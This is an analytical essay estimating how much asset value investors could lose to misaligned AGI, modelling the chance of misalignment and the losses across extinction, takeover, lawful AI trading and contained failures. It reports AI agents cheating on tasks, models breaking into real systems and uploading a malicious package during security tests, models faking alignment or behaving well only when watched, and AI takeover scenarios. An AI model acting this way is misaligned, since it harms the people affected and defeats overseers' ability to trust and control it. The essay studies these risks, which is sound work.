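Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could in theory care about nothing but paperclips, but thinks such a mind would be hard to produce. In people, knowledge and understanding tend to go along with better morals, and separating them usually takes some effort. An AI that learned from human writing might therefore absorb human values too. The essay replies that an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. For example, King Lear's elder daughters got his kingdom by understanding what he wanted to hear.

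Aaronson's argument makes the most alien goals less likely. It does less to reduce B, because humans have done a trillion dollars of damage despite having human values.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for control. He said that few of the smartest scientists want to be leaders, and that AI assistants won't want to take over unless somebody builds that drive into them. But an AI with no desire for control could still seek it as a means to another goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated environment. The teams were rewarded only for hiding successfully or for finding the hiders, yet both learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them, and the hiders locked these in place so that the seekers couldn't use them.

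However, nobody was trying to stop those AIs from grabbing things. Real developers will try, which is the main reason Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%. Training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might remove most of the tendency. A system could pass by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about what happened after its release, had enough to gain from being released, and avoided detection by people looking for such pretense. Companies also have reason to be careful, since they would face lawsuits, regulation and public anger, and their own staff would be in danger. These seem like the best arguments for a low B. They depend on developers testing thoroughly and delaying a product when the tests go badly, which is harder when a competitor is a few months behind.

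Anders Sandberg argues that, unless one system very suddenly becomes far more powerful than the rest, there will be many agents of similar power who don't want to be wiped out and can cooperate against a dangerous one. This is a reason to expect less damage from misaligned AGI, so it belongs mostly in C.

### What AI systems did in 2026

The behaviour of current systems is the only direct evidence, and it is mixed. Gray Swan, a security company, tests how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. In 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

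Under the widest definition, misalignment already exists, and B would be close to 100% unless methods improve a great deal. The large differences between models also suggest that misalignment isn't a fixed property of the technology, and that B depends on who builds AGI and how carefully they build it. But a cheating rate can't be used as B. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of a million tasks cheats 8,000 times, which could cost a trillion dollars or almost nothing, depending on the tasks.

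More serious cases came from Anthropic, which disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

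These incidents show that a capable AI can do unauthorised damage in the real world even after its developer has tried to train it not to. The models were doing the hacking they had been told to do, but in the wrong place, so the incidents aren't examples of an AI seeking power for its own purposes. They are better evidence for the fourth premise (a trillion dollars of damage) than for the fifth (permanent loss of control). A much more capable AI that was equally reckless could do far more harm, although developers now know about the problem and can work on it.

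Good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until open defiance was worth the risk. A low cheating rate could mean that a model is aligned or that it behaves well when it suspects it is being tested.

Some experts have become more worried. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). This is one person's judgement, given without a probability, but it is more informative when a relative optimist changes his mind than when a pessimist issues another warning.

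Evidence of this sort may not bring the two sides much closer. The participants in Karger's follow-up project forecast how various events before 2030 would change their estimates. Even the most informative event was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation without help.

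### Choosing a value

This table lists the values of B implied by each set of estimates. For the two surveys, the range comes from assuming that 40% to 70% of seriously harmful misalignment ends in disempowerment.

| Estimate | Published risk of catastrophe | Implied B |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, median (Grace and colleagues) | 5%, given AGI | 7–13% |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean (Grace and colleagues) | 9%, given AGI | 13–23% |
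| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% by 2070 | 21% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | over 10% by 2070 | at least 26–40% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026, median | 25% by 2100 | 38–66% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026, mean | 34% by 2100 | 51–89% |

A reasonable central value is 40%, the average of the midpoints for the researchers' mean (18%), Carlsmith's later estimate (33%) and the safety leaders' mean (70%). This could be too high, because it gives a lot of weight to the safety leaders, who are unusually worried. But it could also be too low, because the researchers answered before most of the relevant evidence existed, and because Sanjay's line B assumes no extra push on alignment, whereas survey respondents presumably allow for whatever safety work they expect. The evidence doesn't show precisely how much each consideration should count.

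A low value could be 10%, which is in the middle of the range implied by the median researcher. It would suit an investor who thinks that training and testing will catch most dangerous behaviour, or that serious trouble will come long after AGI. Someone who fully shares the sceptics' view could choose a lower value, but would have to explain why systems that already break into other people's computers by mistake will do so little damage once they are far more capable.

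The high value is 80%, which is near the top of the range implied by the safety leaders' mean. It fits the view that competition will push companies to release AGI before anyone knows how to check its goals. A much higher value would require near certainty that alignment will fail, even though the best of today's agents cheat in fewer than 1% of runs and nobody has yet seen how they behave with real power.

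## How much asset value would be lost if AGI were misaligned?

Line C of the model, the share of asset value that owners would expect to lose if AGI were misaligned, is 50%. None of the surveys behind A and B covered asset prices, so an investor has to work out C by listing the ways misaligned AGI could turn out, estimating the loss in each, and averaging the losses.

The losses could range from almost nothing to everything. AGI counts as misaligned here only if its unintended goals lead to at least $1 trillion of damage. That is just 0.7% of the $143.3 trillion that *'Climate Value at Risk' of global financial assets* (Dietz, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) used as an estimate of the world's financial assets outside banks in 2013.

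Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. For example, the US government's terrorism insurance programme has asked them what they would pay out if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. One group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and underwriters would independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The aim is to account for disasters that have no precedent, although any list will still miss some that nobody has imagined.

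### The same average from different outcomes

Suppose an investor thinks that misaligned AGI has a 30% chance of destroying all asset value, a 40% chance of destroying half, and a 30% chance of destroying none. Then C is 0.3 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 0% = 50%, the same as Sanjay's figure.

Other beliefs also average 50%. The differences between them matter when an investor considers a particular action, because most actions would prevent some outcomes and not others. The last column of this table shows what C would be if an action turned every total loss into no loss but left partial losses unchanged.

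| Belief about misaligned AGI | C | Chance of losing everything | C without total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% lose all, 40% lose half, 30% lose nothing | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% lose all, 50% lose nothing | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Certain to lose half | 50% | 0% | 50% |

An action that only prevents takeovers might therefore be worth all of C to one investor and nothing to another, even though both enter 50% in the model.

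### What would happen to shares, bonds and land

Four outcomes cover most of the possibilities: human extinction, an AI takeover that leaves survivors, misaligned AI that works and trades within existing law, and a failure that people contain.

If humans went extinct, shares, bonds and land would lose all their value to people, because nobody would be left to own them. The land would still exist, and AI systems might keep some of the factories running. It isn't obvious that this counts as a financial loss, and I discuss that question below.

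If AI takes over and some people survive, most financial assets would still lose nearly all their value. A share is a claim on a company's profits, and a government bond is a promise to pay out of future taxes. Both depend on courts and governments, which would no longer have power. Company bonds rank ahead of shares in a bankruptcy, but that ranking needs a court to enforce it. Land is a partial exception, because survivors could live on it and grow food. That would do little for a pension fund, which owns its farmland and offices through entries in a register that no government would enforce.

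If misaligned AI stays within the law, courts, taxes and currencies would continue to function. Land might rise in value, since AI systems would need sites for data centres and power plants. Governments would keep paying their bondholders, although very fast growth would probably raise interest rates and lower the price of long-dated bonds. Shares in companies that sell what AI systems buy would do well, but shares in companies that had expected to keep the AI's earnings would do badly if the AI won the right to keep them itself.

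In a contained failure, a misaligned system might disable payment networks or power grids for several weeks before people shut it down. Shares would probably fall furthest. Government bonds could rise as investors looked for safety, or fall if governments borrowed heavily to pay for repairs. Land would lose value mainly where the damage was. Much of the fall in asset prices would be temporary, so an investor who could wait for them to recover would lose less than the initial drop.

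### Would property rights survive?

The argument that people would lose their assets in a takeover by misaligned AGI is that ownership depends on enforcement. Owning something means that other people, and ultimately the police and the army, will stop anyone else from taking it. A takeover would remove that protection. The Spanish, for example, had more military power than the Aztecs and took their gold.

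If there were many AI systems, they might respect each other's property to avoid the losses from fighting. But they could do this without respecting human property, much as people have laws about land but ignore the territories that dogs mark. Even an AI that followed the letter of human law might be clever enough to persuade owners to sign everything away.

Matthew Barnett, who often argues against the usual case for AI risk, doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He instead expects misaligned AI systems to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their work for property. Since both sides gain from trade, he thinks such systems could well leave people better off. He compares them to genetically engineered humans, who might be much cleverer than everyone else but would still mostly work within existing institutions.

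The first argument describes what would happen to property after an AGI takeover, while Barnett thinks a takeover is unlikely. An investor could accept both and conclude that C depends mainly on how often serious misalignment leads to a takeover.

Barnett's argument is strongest while AI systems need things that people can supply or refuse. It gets weaker as these systems own more of the economy and do more of the work, because they then have less to lose by changing the rules. The peaceful AI he describes would also often do too little damage to count as misaligned here, so much of his argument is a reason to lower B. Only the more harmful cases belong in C.

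Owners could also lose assets without a takeover or any change in the law. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* points out that capital keeps its value only if institutions can still establish who owns what. If AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce, an investor might struggle to prove ownership or to check that a company was paying everything it owed.

### How many people would survive a takeover?

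In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects about 50% of people to die if there is a takeover, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with people that the AIs mostly honour, so the definition excludes Barnett's trading AI.

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, because AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as possible could make the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. He gives this a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. The takeover itself might also kill people, because a pandemic or a war could help the AI systems win. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to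 kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He also gives an 8% chance that AI systems kill many people because of something they want to do to them, including a 4% chance of extinction.

These add up to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about 50%.

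Keeping people alive would take very few resources, which is why the estimate isn't higher. Greenblatt thinks it would delay industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that. He gives around a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient. A reader who replied to him put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, partly because an alignment effort good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover.

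Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, also expects more deaths, with about 89% of people dying if AI takes over. He thinks people would fight back once they saw the oceans starting to boil, so the AI would either lose or have to destroy them. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids tend to limit the damage until they fail, and that deaths then rise very quickly.

This disagreement matters little for asset values, because an AI that spares people's lives might not preserve their investments. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very weak motive to spare people might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere. Saving the Earth as well would take more resources, though probably still less than a billionth of those available. An AI that did so might leave people with plenty of land, but it would have no obvious reason to divide it according to who held shares before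 the takeover.

### Is extinction a financial loss?

A pension fund with £100bn of assets that owes £100bn in pensions would be £100bn short if an AGI takeover destroyed the assets but left the pensioners alive. If everyone died, the assets would be lost, but the fund would no longer owe any pensions, so it would have no shortfall. If loss is measured by the shortfall, extinction should count as a loss of zero.

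The same conclusion follows if the fund considers only futures in which someone is alive to receive a pension. Suppose it could pay £5bn to remove a 5% chance of extinction. In every future with living pensioners, it would have £100bn if it didn't pay and £95bn if it did, so paying would look like a waste.

But the fund has to decide whether to pay before it knows which of those futures will happen. Not paying gives it a 95% chance of having £100bn for its members, and paying gives it £95bn for certain. The expected amount is £95bn either way, so this is the break-even point for a disaster in which the fund loses its assets but people survive.

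The model is about prevention, so it makes sense to count human extinction as a total loss. Preventing extinction makes it more likely that there will be people to use the money, whereas nobody would buy insurance that paid out only after extinction, because the money would be useless. Counting the loss as zero would also mean paying more to prevent a takeover that spared the pensioners than one that killed them, an odd result that comes from leaving out the value of their lives.

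### Markets that investors lost

Total loss has precedents in national stock markets. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2024) treats investors as having lost everything in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949. Both markets stayed closed until the early 1990s. Russia was a sizeable market, with 5.9% of the value of the world's shares at the end of 1899, while China had 0.34%.

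Most of what these investors owned still existed afterwards. Dimson and colleagues acknowledge that the expropriations could be called a redistribution of wealth, although the investors still lost what they owned. Similarly, after an AI takeover, factories might run better than ever but benefit someone other than their original owners.

The comparison with the Russian and Chinese revolutions fails because each was confined to one country. An investor who in 1917 held every market in proportion to its size at the end of 1899 would have lost about 6% of the portfolio by losing everything in Russia. Shareholders in some Chinese companies may also have recovered something from the companies' assets in Hong Kong and Taiwan. A worldwide takeover would leave no foreign assets to recover. Even a disaster confined to one country could now be much worse for a global investor, because the US makes up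 around 62% of the world's stock market.

Investment Officer, a trade publication, lists 2022 as a second total wipeout of the Russian market. The companies were still operating, but sanctions and Russian restrictions cut foreign investors off from their shares. German bondholders also lost everything in the hyperinflation of 1922–23, even though no one abolished their bonds, because they were owed a fixed number of marks and the marks became worthless. Bonds can therefore be more vulnerable than shares or land in an upheaval that leaves property law intact.

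### Wars and crashes

Past wars and crashes are a better guide to losses from a contained failure. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that shares and bonds have each had very large falls since 1900, including several of more than 70% after inflation. But a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds never fell by more than 50%. The two world wars and the oil shock of 1973–74 led to three of the six worst episodes for large stock markets.

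The 50% figure is a reasonable guide to how bad a contained failure could be for a mixed portfolio, but losses could be larger. After each of those crashes, people and governments were still in charge and wanted markets to recover. If people were still fighting a misaligned AI in a badly damaged world, rebuilding might take longer or fail.

Slow losses can exceed those from a crash. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) compares share prices in 39 markets between 1921 and 1996. After inflation, prices rose by 4.3% a year in the US, more than in any other country, while the median elsewhere was 0.8%. At those rates, $1 would grow over 75 years to about $23 in the US and $1.80 in the median market, before dividends. *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, an NBER summary of an earlier version of the study, describes how financial crises, political upheaval,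 expropriation and war repeatedly disrupted markets.

By this measure, an investor in the median market ended up with 92% less than one in the US. That exaggerates the damage, because the US was the luckiest country. But the comparison does show that investors can lose most of what they might have had without a total loss.

### The closest method: climate value at risk

The study by Dietz and colleagues is the closest fit for the model because it estimates how much a future danger, climate change, reduces the value of assets today. It values an asset as the sum of its future payouts, discounted at the return investors require. It assumes company earnings remain a roughly constant share of the economy, so it can use forecasts of economic growth in place of forecasts of payouts. The loss is the difference between the value of assets with and without climate change.

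Dietz and colleagues ran the calculation many times with different assumptions about productivity, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and the damage from extreme warming. Without new efforts to cut emissions, the average loss was 1.8% of the value of global financial assets, or $2.5 trillion. There was a 1% chance of losing at least 16.9%, or $24.2 trillion.

An investor could estimate C the same way, by forecasting payouts with aligned and misaligned AGI and comparing their present values. But the 1.8% is comparable to D rather than C, because it averages over futures in which climate change does little harm and futures in which it does a lot. Sanjay's original D of 5% is nearly three times as high.

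An estimate for AGI would also have to drop the assumption linking earnings to economic growth, because an economy run by misaligned AI might grow enormously while human shareholders received nothing. Nearly every input would also be a guess, like the one about extreme warming on which the worst climate losses heavily depend. When Dietz and colleagues replaced that guess with a more moderate one, the loss at the 99th percentile fell from 16.9% to 9.6%.

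### When the loss happens

A later loss takes less of today's value from an investor who spends the payouts in the meantime. Suppose a share pays out a constant fraction y of its price each year, and that investors discount future payouts at rate r while the payouts grow at rate g. The price is then the current annual payout divided by r − g, which means that y equals r − g. For each £1 of today's price, the payouts around year t contribute y × e^(−yt) per year. Adding up everything after year T gives:

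Share of today's price that depends on payouts after year T = e^(−yT)

If y is 2% and T is 20 years, the fraction is e^(−0.4), or 67%. A disaster in 20 years that made the shares worthless would destroy 67% of today's value, because the investor would already have received the other 33%.

| Payout each year | Total loss in 10 years | In 20 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the price | 82% | 67% | 45% |
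| 4% of the price | 67% | 45% | 20% |

The exact year isn't known. If a total loss is certain within 20 years and equally likely at any moment in that time, the average share of asset value exposed is 82% at a 2% yield.

Payouts received before the disaster reduce the loss only if the investor takes them out and spends them. If they go back into the fund, they buy more assets that the disaster also destroys, so everything is exposed no matter how long the disaster takes to arrive. Moving the payouts into another investment doesn't help if misaligned AGI would destroy that as well. Similarly, the owner of a ten-year bond gets the money back before a disaster in year 20, but loses it anyway if it goes into another bond.

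A 65-year-old already drawing a pension therefore has much less at stake than a 35-year-old who won't draw one for 30 years. This is one reason for Sanjay's adjustment between generations.

A boom before the loss makes it harder to say how much owners have lost. If AGI triples the value of a £100bn fund to £300bn, then turns out to be misaligned and destroys 40% of that value, the fund has £180bn left, which is £80bn more than it started with. But if the AGI had been aligned, the fund would have had £300bn, so misalignment cost it £120bn.

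The second comparison is the relevant one for an investor deciding whether to pay for alignment, because alignment would have saved the £120bn. In this example, C is 40%. The model multiplies that by today's £100bn to get £40bn, so it leaves out any part of the boom that today's prices don't already include.

### A range for C

The most important input is how often serious misalignment leads to a takeover. Carlsmith estimated 40%, and the survey-based values of B are based on a range of 40% to 70%. The central case here uses the midpoint of that range, 55%, and Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover.

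The average losses in the other outcomes are judgements. A takeover with survivors costs owners 95%, which allows for a small chance that the AI leaves some property alone. AI that trades within the law costs them 10%, because gains on some assets would offset much of the harm. A contained failure costs them 20%, because most such failures would be milder than the worst crashes of the last century and markets would partly recover.

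| Outcome, given misaligned AGI | Average loss | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 3% | 14% | 23% |
| Takeover with survivors | 95% | 9% | 41% | 69% |
| AI trades within the law | 10% | 44% | 15% | 0% |
| Contained failure | 20% | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| **C** | | **25%** | **60%** | **90%** |
| C if extinction counts as zero | | 22% | 46% | 67% |

The central value of C is 60%, slightly above Sanjay's 50%. If everyone died in every takeover, C would rise by only two percentage points, because survivors lose nearly everything anyway. But for an investor who counted extinction as zero loss, the same change would reduce C from 46% to about 8%. How to count extinction therefore matters far more than how likely it is. These figures assume that the fund reinvests its payouts. For a fund that pays out 2% a year and faces a loss at a random time in the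 next 20 years, the central value would be about 49%.

The low value, 25%, suits an investor who finds Barnett mostly convincing and thinks people would contain most failures. Such an investor should be careful about combining it with a B taken from a survey of catastrophe, because that B rises as the assumed chance of takeover falls. For the AI safety leaders' median, reducing the assumed chance of takeover from 70% to 40% lowers C from about 72% to 49% but raises B from 38% to 66%, so their product only moves from 27% to 32%.

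The high estimate is 90%. It fits the view that an AGI able to do a trillion dollars of damage against its makers' wishes could usually take over, and that what it left to survivors would depend little on what they had owned before.

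## Which input changes the result most?

B, the probability that AGI would be misaligned, changes the result most because reasonable estimates of it differ by a factor of eight. Doubling any one of A, B and C doubles D, the expected loss across the portfolio, so how much each input can change the result depends on how uncertain it is.

### Proportions and percentage points

An elasticity is the percentage change in a result divided by the small percentage change in an input that caused it. D is A × B × C, so its elasticity with respect to each of the three is 1. If A rises by a tenth, from 20% to 22%, D also rises by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%. Raising either B or C from 50% to 55% has the same effect. Raising all three by a tenth increases D by about a third, to about 6.7%, because the increases multiply.

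A change of one percentage point is different, because a point is a larger proportion of a small number than of a big one. The partial derivative gives the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed. For a product of three numbers, it is the product of the other two:

- ∂D/∂A = B × C = 0.25
- ∂D/∂B = A × C = 0.10
- ∂D/∂C = A × B = 0.10

Raising A from 20% to 21% adds 0.25 percentage points to D, or £250m for a fund of £100bn. Raising either B or C from 50% to 51% adds 0.10 points, or £100m. F, the loss appetite on AI companies, is D divided by 20%, so the same changes raise it five times as much, by 1.25 points for A and 0.5 points for B or C.

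The smallest of the three inputs has the largest effect per point. At the central values from the preceding sections (60% for A, 40% for B and 60% for C), that input is B. Adding one point to B adds 0.36 points to D, while adding one point to A or C adds 0.24. If two people agree on the other inputs but one thinks AGI is 20% likely and the other 25%, the second person's expected loss is a quarter higher, compared with only a twelfth higher if their estimates are 60% and 65%.

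### Comparing the ranges

The forecasts of AGI's arrival gave a range of 30–90% for A, the evidence on misalignment gave 10–80% for B, and the list of possible outcomes gave 25–90% for C. This table changes one input at a time, first with the other two at Sanjay's original values and then at the central values. E, the share of the portfolio in AI companies, stays at 20%.

| Input changed | D (others original) | F (others original) | D (others central) | F (others central) |
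|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 14.4% | 72% |
| A = 30% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 7.2% | 36% |
| A = 40% | 10% | 50% | 9.6% | 48% |
| A = 90% | 22.5% | 112.5% | 21.6% | 108% |
| B = 10% | 1% | 5% | 3.6% | 18% |
| B = 80% | 8% | 40% | 28.8% | 144% |
| C = 25% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 6% | 30% |
| C = 90% | 9% | 45% | 21.6% | 108% |
| All three low | 0.75% | 3.75% | 0.75% | 3.75% |
| All three high | 64.8% | 324% | 64.8% | 324% |

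Raising B from its low to its high value multiplies D by 8, compared with 3.6 for C and 3 for A, whatever values the other inputs have. The effect in percentage points depends on the other inputs. With the central values, B moves D by 25 points, compared with 16 for C and 14 for A. With the original values, B moves D by only 7 points and A moves it by 15, because the original A of 20% is below its entire current range and a low A limits the effect of B.

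D increases 86-fold when A, B and C all move from their low values to their high values. If research settled B at its central value and left A and C as uncertain as before, D would range from 3% to 32.4%, a factor of 11. Settling only A in this way would leave a factor of 29, and settling only C a factor of 24. An investor who can fund research on only one input should therefore choose B.

Even so, A accounts for most of the change since Sanjay wrote the post in 2022. Raising A from the original 20% to 60% triples D. Replacing the original B with its central value reduces D by a fifth, and doing the same for C raises D by a fifth. A now has less room than B to raise D further, because no probability can exceed 100%. Raising A from 60% to 100% would multiply D by about 1.7, while B could in principle rise from 40% to 100% and multiply D by 2.5.

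B's range would be much wider if it included the strongest sceptics. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gave forecasts that imply a 0.11% chance of extinction by 2100, given powerful AI. If serious misalignment has a 14% chance of ending in extinction, as in the central case for C, their B is about 0.8%. With the other inputs at their central values, D would be 0.3%. An investor who takes both the sceptics and the most worried experts seriously has a hundredfold range for B, and the uncertainty about A and C hardly matters by comparison.

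### A loss appetite above 100%

Several values of F in the table are above 100%, which happens whenever A × B × C is larger than E.

In the row where A is 90% and B and C have their original values, a £100bn fund would lose an average of £22.5bn to misaligned AGI, but it has only £20bn in AI companies. On average, the fund would do better if those companies became worthless and the danger disappeared than if nothing changed. It can't lose more than £20bn on them, since shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts. If the fund were to give up the full £22.5bn to remove the danger, the other £2.5bn would have to come from elsewhere, such as lower returns on other holdings or direct payments for safety research.

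An F above 100% therefore means that losing everything on AI companies would still cost the fund less than the danger does. It doesn't measure how much the fund could lose on those companies. The threshold is the same if the investor measures the net fall in the AI holdings' expected value, including the protection they would receive. When D and E are both 20%, the AI holdings have an expected value of £16bn with no action, and protection is worth £16bn to the rest of the portfolio, so the trade again breaks even exactly when the AI holdings lose everything.

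These figures assume that the money removes all of the danger. If it removed only a tenth, even the 324% in the last row would fall to 32.4%.

### Which companies count?

E is the one input that an investor can look up, although its value depends on which companies count as "doing AI work". MSCI (2026) publishes the weights of the largest companies in its World index, which covers 1,248 large and mid-sized companies in 23 developed countries. On 30 October 2026, the four companies Sanjay named (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft) made up 11.5% of the index. Adding the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom brings the total to 18.4%, close to the original 20%, and then adding Apple and Tesla brings it to 25.3%.

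The share is higher in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, the market analyst Jim Bianco (2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that together made up 48.7% of the index's value in October. The list comes from a classification by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan and includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Bianco acknowledges that no such list is perfect.

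E is so high partly because the US market has become unusually concentrated. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants*, the ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the S&P 500 by mid-2025, a level last seen in the mid-1960s. The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (2026) put the technology sector's share well above its level in the dotcom bubble.

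These are proportions of a stock market, and most pension funds also own other assets. A fund with 60% in the World index and 40% in bonds would have only 11% of its money in the six companies' shares. Stock indices also leave out privately owned AI developers, which a large fund might hold through a venture capital fund.

| Companies and portfolio | E | F if D is 5% | F if D is 14.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
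| Sanjay's four companies, World index | 11.5% | 43% | 125% |
| Those four plus Nvidia and Broadcom, World index | 18.4% | 27% | 78% |
| Those six plus Apple and Tesla, World index | 25.3% | 20% | 57% |
| Bianco's 41 companies, S&P 500 | 48.7% | 10% | 30% |
| Six companies, 60% World index and 40% bonds | 11.0% | 45% | 131% |

A £100bn fund should pay at most £5bn in every row if D is 5%, and at most £14.4bn if D is 14.4%. A larger E spreads the same sum over more holdings. A 1% increase in E lowers F by about 1% and has no effect on D. Two investors who agree about the danger could therefore report loss appetites of 43% and 10%, so a figure for F means little without the list of companies it covers.

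The list should consist of the companies that would bear the cost of the action. If the action is to move engineers at AI developers onto alignment work, an electricity company pays nothing and doesn't belong in E, even if its share price depends on the AI boom. If the action is to slow AI development, utilities and chip companies would also lose sales, so a list like Bianco's would be more appropriate.

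### When the estimates move together

An investor who isn't sure of an input might consider several possible values for it. Suppose A is 20%, and that B and C are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Both average 50%, as in the original model. There are four combinations:

| B | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 16.2% |

If B and C are independent, all four rows are equally likely and D averages 5%. If B and C always move together, only the first and last rows are possible, and D averages 8.2%. If they always move in opposite directions, D is 1.8%.

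The general rule is:

mean of (B × C) = (mean of B) × (mean of C) + covariance of B and C

Covariance measures how much two quantities tend to be high or low at the same time. In this example, the covariance is 0.16 when B and C move together, and multiplying that by A gives the extra 3.2 points.

The 8.2% figure is consistent with the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. C is the expected loss given that AGI is misaligned, and misalignment would itself be evidence about which row is true. If B and C move together, misalignment is nine times as likely in the 90% row as in the 10% row, so an investor who imagines that it has happened should be 90% sure of being in the 90% row. C is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, and 20% × 50% × 82% is 8.2%. Using 50% for C gives 5%, which is too low because it ignores this evidence.

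The inputs probably move together. If alignment is very hard, AGI is more likely to be misaligned, and a misaligned AGI may also be harder to contain. If people take safety seriously, B and C would probably both be lower. A and B are also likely to rise together, because AGI that arrives soon leaves less time for alignment research. However, if B is inferred from surveys of catastrophe, it falls as C rises.

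Suppose each input has a 25% chance of taking its low value, a 50% chance of taking its central value and a 25% chance of taking its high value. The average D is then 15% if the three inputs are independent, 23.6% if they always move together, and about 12% if A is independent but B and C move in opposite directions. Having all three move together instead of independently therefore raises the average D by more than half, slightly more than raising A from 60% to 90% does.

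### Why the average can be far above the median

In the example with four combinations, if the inputs are independent, D has an average of 5% but a median of 1.8%. Multiplication tends to produce this pattern. One low input makes the whole product low, and high inputs can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%. Most combinations therefore give a low result, and the few in which every input is high pull up the average.

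Froolow, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor with a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk for *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay. The survey asked for the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then simulated 5,000 respondents by picking a survey answer at random for each step, so each simulated respondent usually combined answers from different people. The overall risk was below 3% for about half of the simulated respondents and at least 50% for about 5% of them.

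The essay's headline figure was 1.6%. This is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by turning each of the 5,000 simulated probabilities into odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. A geometric mean gives much more weight to very small numbers than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same simulations was 9.65%, about six times as high.

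Several people replied that the ordinary average is the right one for a bet. One described a game that the player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The average is 25%, which is how often a player would win over many games if the second coin were chosen again each time. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A player who used 9% would turn down a bet that paid $80 for a win and cost $20 for a loss, even though it makes $5 on average.

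An investor deciding what to pay for protection is in the same position as the player, because D is meant to be an average loss. In the example with an average of 5% and a median of 1.8%, a £100bn fund that used the median would pay at most £1.8bn to remove an expected loss of £5bn.

Another objection was that mixing answers from different people treats each person's views on the steps as unrelated. Suppose Aida gives 10% for each of A, B and C, and Bjorn gives 99% for each. Multiplying the three gives a D of 0.1% for Aida and 97% for Bjorn, which average about 49%. If an investor instead picks each answer at random from either person, the average D falls to 16%, because most of the mixtures combine Bjorn's pessimism about one step with Aida's optimism about another, a view that neither of them holds.

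When Froolow kept each person's answers together instead of mixing them with other people's, the ordinary average rose from 9.65% to about 17.3%, though a few missing answers may explain some of the gap. The headline figure also depended heavily on a small number of very low answers. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow conceded that the method is very sensitive to correlation, but maintained that the whole distribution matters more than any way of averaging it.

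The distribution does matter to an investor who can learn more before paying. Froolow compares this to owning a house that has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it. It would make sense to find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. Suppose removing the danger costs £4bn, and D is 0.2%, 1.8% or 16.2%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. A £100bn fund that pays without knowing D gains £1bn on average. If it could find out D first, it would pay only in the worst case. It would then gain £12.2bn a quarter of the time, or about £3bn on average, so finding out would be worth about £2bn.

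The gap between the average and the median is much smaller in this model than in Froolow's simulation, because this model has only three inputs and none varies by more than a factor of eight. With the 25%, 50% and 25% weights and independent inputs, the average D is 15% and the median is 12%. There is a 50% chance that D is between about 5% and 22%.

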